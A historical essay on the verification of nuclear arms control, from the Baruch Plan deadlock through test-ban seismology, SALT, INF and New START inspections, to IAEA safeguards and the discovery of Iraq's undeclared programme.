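In a more balanced order, the United States might have stopped making bombs and let the Authority check the output of its plants while the survey was under way in both countries. The consultants had suggested that the Authority might need to keep interim accounts of American production from its earliest days. A halt would have given the Soviet Union something in return for the survey, while the United States kept its existing bombs. But it would have been a real sacrifice for the United States, whose arsenal was still small, and it would not have protected Soviet sites from attack. In the negotiations, American policy on timing never went beyond the promise to disarm once safeguards were effective.

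### Deadlock, 1946–1949

In October 1946 a scientific committee of the Commission reported that it had found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. The Soviet representative called this conclusion hypothetical, because most of the information came from the United States and was incomplete. At the end of December the Commission approved its first report, based largely on the American proposals, by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Baruch then resigned. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, describes his plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

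The talks continued anyway, and in 1947 the Soviet Union proposed 12 amendments. One would have let the control body take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks this phrase was worth exploring because it might have moved the argument from the Security Council's veto to the less sensitive question of the control body's powers. But the United States insisted on its original veto proposal, which left little room for that change.

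The delegates also failed to agree on what it meant to destroy a bomb. The Soviet amendment called for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons. The Americans preferred "disposal", which meant dismantling the mechanism and putting the nuclear material to peaceful use. The difference mattered for verification because a state that kept the material could make another bomb from it. The American representative argued that control of the material was the real problem. His Soviet counterpart answered that he would not discuss control separately from destruction, and the delegates returned to debating the order of steps.

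A second report followed in September 1947, and this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In May 1948 the Commission admitted it had reached an impasse, with its text on stages unchanged since the first report. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the reports that summer. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the Commission's work in November.

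By January 1952 the Soviet delegation was proposing that prohibition and control take effect at the same time. This removed much of the dispute over sequence, but by then the United States was no longer the only country with a bomb.

### The American reassessment of 1950

In April 1950 Acheson, now Secretary of State, asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American atomic programme, whether the United Nations plan still made sense. Its acting chairman, Sumner Pike, replied that the basic science had not changed, but that new techniques might require some adjustments. For example, if engineers learned to produce neutrons on a large scale without reactors, states could make bomb material from thorium without natural uranium, and thorium would then need controls as strict as those on uranium. The hydrogen bomb under development would add tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to the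 list of dangerous materials.

Pike gave more weight to three changes that "profoundly alter the presuppositions" of the plan. The Soviet Union now had the bomb. The United States, at least, had accumulated large stocks of uranium-235 and plutonium. Civilian atomic power was also developing more slowly than people had hoped, which weakened the case for an Authority that would promote it as well as control it.

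Pike did not explain in detail why the stocks mattered, but an Authority that controls every mine can account only for future production. It cannot easily tell how much material a government made before the Authority existed. A state that hides 5% of its material keeps half a bomb's worth if it has enough for ten bombs, and 50 bombs' worth if it has enough for a thousand. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. Each year of deadlock therefore made any error in the first inventory more dangerous.

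### Explanations of the failure

One explanation is that the American plan was badly designed. Wu argues that the American side relied too heavily on a technical solution and paid little attention to what the Soviet Union could accept. Baruch's position on the veto and the lack of a timetable each gave Moscow a political reason to oppose the plan without discussing its technical merits. Even if the Americans had corrected these mistakes, the Soviet Union would still have had to admit foreigners, and the United States would still have had to disarm before it could be sure of Soviet compliance. Wu also concludes that the necessary concessions were probably greater than those states normally make.

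Another explanation concerns secrecy and espionage. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and could not quickly exploit poor ore. Officials who expected a long monopoly had less reason to compromise. Bush and Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which proved more accurate. Soviet spies had already obtained information from the bomb programme through scientists such as Klaus Fuchs, so American disclosures were a weaker inducement to cooperate. The discovery of Soviet spying may also have hardened American opinion, though Zaidi and Dafoe find historians divided on how much it affected policy.

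The third explanation is that neither government wanted an agreement on terms the other could offer. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspection. The Digital Archive's documents suggest that he and Molotov followed the negotiations closely but may not have believed an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to deter an attack on Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

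Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, any one of which would have made agreement very unlikely. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. Any order of stages would have favoured one side, and any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a threat to the Soviet Union's survival.

This is persuasive about 1946, but the evidence has limits that Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. It is a single case, and there is no similar negotiation with a better timetable to compare it with. They also had far fewer historical studies of Soviet decisions than of American ones, which makes American errors easier to find. Gromyko's statement that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb is strong testimony, but it came forty years later. The United States never set a date for its own disarmament, so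 the Soviet response to such an offer was never tested.

Stalin's opposition to inspection still seems to explain the outcome better than Baruch's drafting does, because it would have blocked almost any order of steps the United States could accept. Zaidi and Dafoe think very different circumstances might have changed this, such as rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces. Two equally armed powers could have exchanged similar concessions at each step, without either having to give up a monopoly or accept the other's.

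## 1958–1991: How much uncertainty the United States and the Soviet Union would accept

By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, so an agreement no longer required one of them to give up a monopoly. They began to discuss a ban on nuclear tests, a much narrower goal than the control of atomic energy. Fallout had made the idea popular. In 1954 an American test of 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

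A test ban also looked easier to verify than the Baruch Plan, because instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away. Western and Soviet-bloc scientists who met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 agreed that sound waves, radio waves and debris would reveal explosions in the air, and that sound would reveal those in the oceans. They had much more trouble with underground tests.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

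If a bomb explodes deep enough underground, the debris stays there and only seismic waves reach the outside world, but earthquakes produce seismic waves too. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical arguments, explains that the scientists in Geneva had records of only one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable in size to Rainier's.

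The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should drop first. But background noise often hides the first movement of a weak signal. Western experts also pointed out that a suspected country could reverse the recorded direction at its own stations by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on those stations.

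The number of stations needed depended on how small an explosion they had to identify. An American study estimated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The conference settled on a British design with 160 to 170 land stations, which was expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That would still leave 20 events unidentified each year by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one, and inspectors would have to visit the sites of those events.

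Within months the Americans became more pessimistic. New tests in Nevada suggested that the British design would reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that a violator could reduce a bomb's signal by a factor of up to 300 by exploding it in a very large cavity. The Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely, and a cavity proved hard to build. By 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million preparing to build a small one but had not started construction.

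Some of the American caution was justified. In December 1961 seismologists estimated the depth of an American explosion in New Mexico at about 130 kilometres, but its real depth was about 350 metres. The criteria the Soviet Union had proposed would have classified it as an earthquake.

### Three inspections or seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts estimated was equivalent to about 20 kilotons. Inspectors would visit about 30% of unidentified seismic events, or roughly 20 a year in the Soviet Union. American officials thought this would be enough to deter cheating. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three inspections that August and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send spies.

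In December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union again offered two or three inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the United States had already lowered its demand from 12–20 to 8–10 and had hoped for a similar move in return. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered between two and four, but Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev answered that inspection was unnecessary and that he had accepted a few inspections only to reach an agreement. In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven, and neither side moved further.

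By then, better earthquake records had led American officials to expect only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union. Inspecting 30% of these, the share they had considered sufficient in 1960, would have taken three to five visits a year.

Suppose there are 15 unidentified events in a year, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that they recognise a test whenever they visit one. If one of the 15 is a secret test, three inspections have a 20% chance of finding it and seven have a 47% chance. If three of the 15 are tests, three inspections have a 52% chance of finding at least one and seven have an 88% chance. Seven inspections were clearly better, but three would have made a series of secret tests risky.

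This calculation favours the smaller quota, because in 1962 the United States had dropped the magnitude threshold and asked for a ban on all tests. The Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 but about 170 above magnitude 4.0, and neither quota would have covered many of those 170.

Jerome Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1963), proposed a compromise on the number of inspections. Almost three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. The United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and add two for the Kuriles alone, which Wiesner thought would deter secret tests about as well as five anywhere. The two sides also disagreed over whether to have seven or three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet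 soil. Wiesner advised Kennedy that these stations added little and that he could give them up. That January, American negotiators had told the Soviet side that any ineffective element would weaken the whole system, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

A treaty based on a technical compromise would still have needed two thirds of the votes in the US Senate. Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive ban had enough support there, even with an inspection quota the Soviet Union would accept. Western governments also feared that a weakly controlled treaty would make it harder to insist on strict controls in later ones, according to ADST (2016), an account drawn from interviews with American diplomats.

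In July 1963 Khrushchev agreed to a ban that left out underground tests, and the delegates completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. Excluding underground tests solved the verification problem because they were the hardest to verify. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development, and more than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next thirty years.

Those tests showed that the experts had been too pessimistic. Seismologists found that when an earthquake and an explosion send equally large waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake produces surface waves about six times larger. By the late 1960s, comparing the two kinds of wave and using better instruments had given the United States the monitoring capability it had wanted in 1963. Almost no Soviet or Chinese earthquakes could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion. The magnitude threshold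 would also have been much stricter than anyone thought, since magnitude 4.75 at the main Soviet test site corresponds to only about 2.5 kilotons.

Kennedy's advisers could not have known all this, and some of the improvement came from studying explosions that a full ban would have prevented. But they judged the treaty by the instruments of the day, even though the United States was already spending heavily on better ones. A government that waits for adequate monitoring may lose the chance to sign a treaty.

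### Iklé on what follows detection

Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in January 1961, while the talks were still going on. He argued that detection alone does not deter, then examined what an injured country could do to a violator. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and that the injured country might not want to sacrifice other policies to keep the sanctions going.

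That left military measures. In Roberts's summary, Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the injured side to the position it would have had without the agreement, from punitive ones, which go further. Restorative measures deter poorly because, if a country resumes testing only after catching its rival testing, the rival is no worse off than without a treaty, and it would have gained had it escaped notice. Iklé put the violator's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the earlier algebra, R is then close to C, and only near-certain detection deters violations.

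Punitive measures might include a larger military build-up than the violation required, so a violator would have to fear a long-term loss. But the injured country would have to pay for the build-up and accept a more dangerous arms race, and Iklé doubted that democracies in the Cold War would reliably do so.

Events later that year showed how slow even a restorative response could be. The nuclear powers had observed an informal moratorium on testing since late 1958. On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and the next day it began a large series of tests for which it had evidently been preparing for some time. The American laboratories had not even had permission to buy cable, in case this looked like preparation to break the moratorium. Detection was immediate, and the United States managed a small underground test within about two weeks. Its full response,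 testing in the atmosphere, did not begin until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet announcement.

The moratorium was not a treaty, so the Soviet Union broke no legal obligation when it resumed testing, but the American military still learned from the episode. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty on condition that the United States kept testing underground, maintained its laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improved its monitoring.

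### "Adequate" verification and the SALT agreements

Satellites made it possible to limit weapons without inspectors. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led in 1972 to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on long-range missiles, and in 1979 to SALT II, which the Senate never approved. The Soviet Union still refused on-site inspection, so the negotiators chose limits that each side could check with satellites and its other national technical means.

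*The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, explains that the SALT agreements limited launchers, such as missile silos and submarine launch tubes, because they were large enough for satellites to photograph. Satellites could not see the warheads inside a missile's nose. In 1987, American intelligence was still unsure whether the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried ten warheads or as many as fourteen.

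Counting rules dealt with this uncertainty by assigning an agreed value to each visible object. If a missile type had been tested with multiple warheads, SALT II counted every missile of that type as carrying multiple warheads, even those that carried only one. START I later assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads, such as ten for the SS-18. Counting rules let two governments agree on a total without looking inside every missile, but the total may be wrong.

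Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Krass's *Verification* (1985), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how treaties gradually supplemented these means with other monitoring methods. It also points out that states kept the right to hide military matters unrelated to a treaty, so the line between legitimate monitoring and spying remained sensitive. A missile in a test flight, for example, broadcasts engineering measurements that help its designers but also show the other side what it can do. Encrypting all of these measurements could conceal a violation, while sending them unencrypted revealed more than the treaty required.

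American officials called verification "adequate" if it would detect cheating on a scale that mattered, even though smaller violations might escape notice.

### "Effective" verification

The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. It considered SALT II and the 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests too hard to verify, and it wanted on-site inspection. Dewey argues that the SALT standard rested on false assumptions, including that the possibility of detection is enough to deter violations. His best example is the Krasnoyarsk radar, which American satellites missed for about 18 months because analysts did not know to look there. The delay did little military harm, but missing a missile factory in an equally neglected place might have been more serious.

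Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's chief advisers on arms control, gave the new standard its best-known definition, under which the United States had to detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. This was the timing condition with a minimum size added. The definition did not require the United States to detect every violation and did not mention inspectors, and a defender of SALT could have accepted almost all of it.

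The practical difference was in how much evidence the government demanded.

| | "Adequate" (SALT, 1970s) | "Effective" (INF and START, from 1987) |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Satellites and other national technical means | The same, plus detailed declarations and on-site inspection |
| What it could check well | Launchers and large construction work | Also declared missiles, their destruction and, later, the warheads on selected missiles |
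| Main remaining doubt | Warheads on each missile, and mobile missiles under cover | Objects hidden at undeclared sites |

How much verification people considered enough also depended on what they thought of the treaty, since an opponent could always ask for one more inspection. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency described verification as "the critical element of arms control", while a Soviet statement called for "reasonable, balanced verification". According to the preface to Krass's book, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all.

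### Inspectors at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It was the first treaty to let American inspectors work on Soviet soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007), and it gave Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States.

A complete ban avoided the problem of a false starting count. Dewey supposes that the Soviet Union declares 440 launchers for its SS-20 missile but has 800. A treaty that halved the declared number would let it destroy 220 and keep 580. Under the ban, no SS-20s were allowed, whatever the starting count. Inspectors still checked the initial declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed, and made short-notice visits to declared sites.

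The ban did not cover the longer-range SS-25, which resembled the SS-20 and came from the same factory at Votkinsk in Russia. Photographs from above could not show which missile was inside a closed container. The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the plant and watch what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) reports that under the INF Treaty and START I the Americans inspected more than 100,000 road vehicles, or about 13 a day, and 11,000 railcars at Votkinsk over 21 years. These inspections gave good evidence about what left Votkinsk, but could not establish whether there was a secret factory elsewhere.

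START I kept the monitors at Votkinsk and added inspections of missile bases, including checks on the number of warheads a missile carried. Each mobile missile had its own serial number for inspectors to record, which made it harder to show them the same missile twice. The parties carried out more than 1,100 inspections. New START, signed in 2010, extended the serial numbers to all long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and ended the permanent presence at Votkinsk. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at other sites.

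These inspections checked a sample of missiles. The host declared how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and the visitors chose a missile to check. If 5 of a base's 50 missiles carried extra warheads, one random check would have a 10% chance of finding one, and ten such checks at similar bases would have about a 65% chance. A government planning a large violation would probably have to falsify many declarations, any of which might be checked next. The Foreign Service Journal, by contrast, describes an inspection as only a snapshot of one place at one time.

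### Fifty hidden warheads

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. If one side secretly deployed 50 more, it would have an advantage of about 3%. The other side would still have its submarines and could destroy the violator many times over, so the violation would be politically serious but would change little militarily.

If the limit is 100, the same 50 warheads give the violator 150 to its rival's 100. It could aim the extra 50 at the rival's few bases and submarine ports and still have 100 left to deter retaliation. If the limit is zero, the violator is the only one of the two with nuclear weapons until its rival can build some.

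Deeper cuts make detection harder as well as more important. Suppose that a 10% advantage is militarily significant, that a violator hides ten warheads at each secret site, and that monitoring has a 10% chance of finding any given site within a year. If each side is limited to 1,550 warheads, a violator needs 155 hidden warheads at 16 sites to gain that advantage, and the chance of finding at least one site within a year is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. If the limit is 100 warheads, the violator needs only ten at one site, and the chance falls to 10%.

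| Permitted warheads | Total with 50 hidden | Advantage from 50 hidden | Hidden warheads that would be significant | Chance of finding a site within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 1,600 | About 3% | 155 | 81% |
| 100 | 150 | 50% | 10 | 10% |
| 0 | 50 | A monopoly | Perhaps 1 | 10% |

The numbers are invented, and the sites might not be independent, since one informer could reveal them all. But to restore the 81% chance at the lower limits, monitoring would have to be about eight times as likely to find each site. A regime that was "good enough" at 1,550 may therefore be far from good enough at 100, even if the inspectors do the same work.

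Ifft points out that no treaty has ever limited warheads in storage. Under New START, 50 undeclared warheads in a bunker would not have broken any limit, and a country planning to violate the treaty could have loaded them onto missiles quickly. Verifying very deep cuts would require inspectors to count the warheads themselves, which is difficult because warheads are small and their design is secret. One method under study is an information barrier, a device that measures an object's radiation and shows only a green or red light, so inspectors learn whether the object matches a warhead without seeing the measurements. It could help confirm a declared warhead but would not help find a hidden one. Ifft thinks no inspection system could ever certify with complete confidence that there are no hidden warheads.

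States might instead protect themselves against hidden warheads by keeping the means to rebuild their own. Ifft expects some nuclear powers to insist on this before they give up all their warheads. But keeping a laboratory and a stock of bomb material, like other forms of readiness, would also shorten their breakout time.

### A disputed missile and the end of the treaties

The INF inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the parties destroyed the last banned missiles, although the ban was permanent. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable. From 2013 the Obama administration raised concerns with Russia about a new ground-launched cruise missile, and Russia repeatedly denied any violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that in October 2016 the United States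 called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's body for such disputes. The commission did not resolve the dispute. In late 2017 the United States identified the missile as the 9M729, and Russia had deployed several battalions of it by then or soon afterwards.

Renewed inspections might not have settled the dispute either. The two governments disagreed about how far the missile could fly, which an inspector cannot determine by looking at it on the ground. The American evidence came from intelligence that Washington was reluctant to publish in full. In August 2019, six years after first raising the matter, the United States withdrew. Russia kept the 9M729, but the withdrawal freed the United States to build its own missiles in the banned range, a restorative response in Iklé's sense.

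There were other causes besides the violation. Anderson and Nelson (2019) argue that the treaty was too closely tied to late Cold War conditions and could not adapt as both governments changed their views of such missiles. Meanwhile, other countries, including China, had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned for its two parties.

Missed violations did not end the other agreements either. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences. START I expired in 2009 and New START replaced it. Ifft judged New START's verification "good enough" in its early years, and the United States certified in 2013 that Russia was complying. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended participation in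 the treaty, and the exchange of data broke down. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, and it expired in February 2026. Each side could still watch the other by satellite, but New START's ban on interfering with those satellites had lapsed.

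## 1970–1997: Timely detection at the IAEA, and Iraq's undeclared programme

The IAEA built its inspection regime to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Its inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway, and for some years they covered only particular reactors and exports. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force from March 1970, greatly expanded their work by requiring every party except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all its peaceful nuclear activities. *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements* (IAEA, 1983) reports that 118 states without nuclear weapons had joined the treaty by the end of 1982, and that 39 of them had significant nuclear activities. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed outside the treaty and ran some facilities without safeguards.

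The parties kept their own reactors, enrichment plants and plutonium, and inspectors checked how the parties used them. The American consultants of 1946 had predicted that such an arrangement would fail. To make it work, the IAEA had to decide how much missing material mattered and how soon it needed to detect the loss.

### Early warning in numbers

The standard safeguards agreement under the NPT calls for "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means removing material from peaceful use to make weapons or "for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to prove what a government intended. The danger signals proposed in 1946 had the same advantage.

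A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts. The IAEA used conversion times to set its timeliness goals, which are the longest it aims to let pass between a diversion and its detection. The table gives the standard values from the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235.

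| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in compounds or unused fuel | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

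These numbers are partly a matter of policy. In 1983 the IAEA called its goals provisional and said that nobody could deduce them from physics alone. It also acknowledged that the established nuclear powers could make a device with less material. The IAEA still gave the same quantities and conversion times in the 2022 edition of its glossary.

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs and made all the other parts of the device. Transport and final assembly would take additional time. Even so, the goals leave almost no time to respond, because in every row the goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. If a state removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection and inspectors discovered the loss a month later, the metal parts could already have been ready for about 20 days. In the timing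 condition, detection has used up most or all of the breakout time for one device before the IAEA investigates, its Board of Governors meets and other governments choose a countermeasure.

One nuclear device would hardly affect the balance between great powers, but the IAEA noted in 1983 that even one significant quantity of material could have local military significance in some countries. Those were often the countries whose neighbours worried most.

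### Looking for 8 kg in 8,000

Inspectors look for diversion mainly through material accountancy. They take the amount of material at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the amount they find at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". At a power reactor, fuel comes in separate assemblies, so inspectors mostly count them. At a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, the material passes through in bulk, so inspectors have to rely on measurements, which are never exact.

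If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Measurement error could easily explain an 8 kg shortfall in the accounts, and a government that had taken the 8 kg could offer that explanation. At a laboratory handling 80 kg a year, the same 1% would be only 0.8 kg, so the problem grows with the size of the industry.

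Inspectors could raise an alarm over smaller discrepancies, but they would then accuse honest operators more often. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm probability of 5% or less, and it plans for either a "high" detection probability of 90% or a "low" one of 20%. In the next table, the 80 kg is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error, and the false-alarm probability is 5%.

| Plutonium removed in the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
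|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 234 kg | 29 | 90% |

At this plant, inspectors using accountancy alone could barely distinguish the theft of one bomb's worth of plutonium from no theft at all. A 90% chance of detecting the theft would require an uncertainty of about 0.03%, roughly one-thirtieth of the level assumed in the example.

Closing the accounts every month makes it easier to detect what the IAEA calls an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once. About 667 kg passes through the plant in a month, so the uncertainty falls to 6.7 kg and the chance of detecting a sudden loss of 8 kg rises to about 33%. But each closing can produce a false alarm, and there are now twelve closings a year instead of one. If a state spreads the theft over twelve months, a protracted diversion, the chance of an alarm in any one month falls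 back to about 6%.

Seals and cameras make up for some of this weakness. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since inspectors last measured its contents. If no one has, they do not have to measure again. A camera records movements between visits, so it may record someone carrying out 8 kg that the measurement error would hide.

The IAEA calls these measures containment and surveillance, and treats them as complements to accountancy. Inspectors cannot tell from a broken seal how much material is missing, or whether somebody broke it by accident. The IAEA also plans for violators to try to deceive it. A state might falsify records, substitute dummy fuel assemblies for real ones, or borrow material from another facility until the inspectors have gone.

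### Wohlstetter's objection

In 1976 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that even perfect accountancy would miss the main danger. Within about ten years, he wrote, many countries could come within hours of a bomb while keeping every agreement they had signed. They could accumulate separated plutonium as reactor fuel while researching the other parts of a weapon. Inspectors would have no diversion to detect while the plutonium stayed where it was recorded, and once a government decided to use it in a bomb, they would have no time to give a useful warning.

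The United States had supplied some of this material. Wohlstetter calculated that between 1968 and 1976 it exported 104 kg of separated plutonium to Japan and 349 kg to West Germany for research. At 8 kg per significant quantity, Japan received about 13 significant quantities and West Germany about 44. During the same period, the United States was refusing to export plants that separate plutonium, although a country that already had separated plutonium was closer to a bomb than one that had only the plant.

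Wohlstetter concluded that governments had to restrict the materials themselves. He wanted the United States to keep refusing to export separation and enrichment plants, to delay separating plutonium for its own power industry for at least five years, and to sell low-enriched uranium on fair terms to countries that agreed to do without such plants. Suppliers would also take back the used fuel. He thought better inspection would be worth having only if accumulating bomb-ready material were itself a violation. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had applied similar reasoning to mines and reactors, but Wohlstetter would have left ownership with states and companies.

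He thought this would cost little, because reusing plutonium could change the price of nuclear electricity by only 1 or 2%. He also wanted to reduce the demand for bombs through alliances and sales of conventional weapons. A threatened country that could rely on others for its defence would have less reason to want a stock of plutonium.

NRDC, an American environmental organisation, also argued that safeguards could not give timely warning of theft or diversion at several important types of nuclear facility.

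In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA replied that safeguards do not have to stop a government physically. The risk of detection should instead make secret diversion a worse choice than the other routes to a bomb. A state could leave the NPT on three months' notice, but its withdrawal would be public, and other governments might treat it as a declaration that the state was about to arm. It could also build a second, secret set of nuclear plants, which would breach the treaty. Safeguards would succeed if they pushed a violator towards one of these more conspicuous or more expensive routes.

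As Iklé had argued, whether the risk of detection deterred a state depended on the consequences of being caught. The IAEA's Board of Governors could report a violation to the Security Council, order the state to correct it, and suspend the state's assistance or membership privileges. The IAEA admitted that earlier collective sanctions, such as those against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968, had not been very effective. It expected the reactions of individual governments to matter more, but governments were very reluctant to say in advance how they would react.

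Wohlstetter's argument is more convincing for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. If a prepared state needs only 7 to 10 days to make the metal parts, even instant detection leaves other governments hardly any time to organise a response. Deterrence may still work, but only against a government that fears the consequences of being caught with a bomb. The IAEA's case is stronger for natural and low-enriched uranium, where more frequent inspections could leave months for a response.

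Governments adopted only part of the remedy. In the late 1970s the main nuclear exporters agreed to attach extra conditions to their sales. Many importing countries objected that the conditions went beyond the NPT, which promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. An international study that ended in 1980 found no easy technical way to keep bomb material out of the civilian industry. It recommended new institutions and, above all, stronger safeguards.

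### What inspectors had missed in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared facilities. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear research centre because it did not trust safeguards to keep Iraq from getting a bomb. The IAEA responded in its 1983 booklet that Iraq had been meeting its safeguards obligations, and that the inspections planned for the main reactor would have been more than adequate to detect any attempted diversion.

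After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights in Iraq than the NPT did. They found a secret nuclear weapons programme, which included work on enriching uranium at sites Iraq had never declared. Some of this work had gone on in buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years, but their routine inspections did not cover those buildings.

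Accountancy could not have exposed these activities, because it compares a state's declared material with what inspectors measure, and the two can agree while the state processes other material elsewhere. The IAEA has described itself as an "objective international auditor", and an auditor checking one company's books may not discover a second company that is missing from them. Mayhew and colleagues write that the system had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities. The standard agreement gave the IAEA the right and the duty to see that safeguards covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, but the agency had few means of finding material that a state did not declare.

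The rules also let inspectors see little of the early stages of uranium production. Under the standard agreement, safeguards do not apply to mining or ore processing, and the full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. An unauthorised mine would have been the first danger signal in the 1946 plan, but under the NPT a national mine was lawful and inspectors did not check where its ore went.

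A violator can choose the route least likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion from a declared plant but only a 5% chance of finding a secret plant. A government that knows this will build the secret plant. Raising the detection rate at declared plants to 99% would make no difference to that government, but raising the chance of finding a secret plant to 20% would make it four times as likely to be caught.

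Iraq had chosen one of the alternatives to diversion that the IAEA named in 1983. If safeguards encouraged that choice, they worked as the IAEA had intended, since a secret programme costs more than diverting material from a declared stock. But the benefit was small as long as nobody was likely to find the secret programme.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA now had to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It had an unusually good opportunity to do this in South Africa, which had voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the government allowed access at "any time, anywhere", so that inspectors could reconstruct past production and confirm that weapons work had ended. In Iraq, comparable access had followed a military defeat. The IAEA needed access arrangements that ordinary governments would accept in peacetime.

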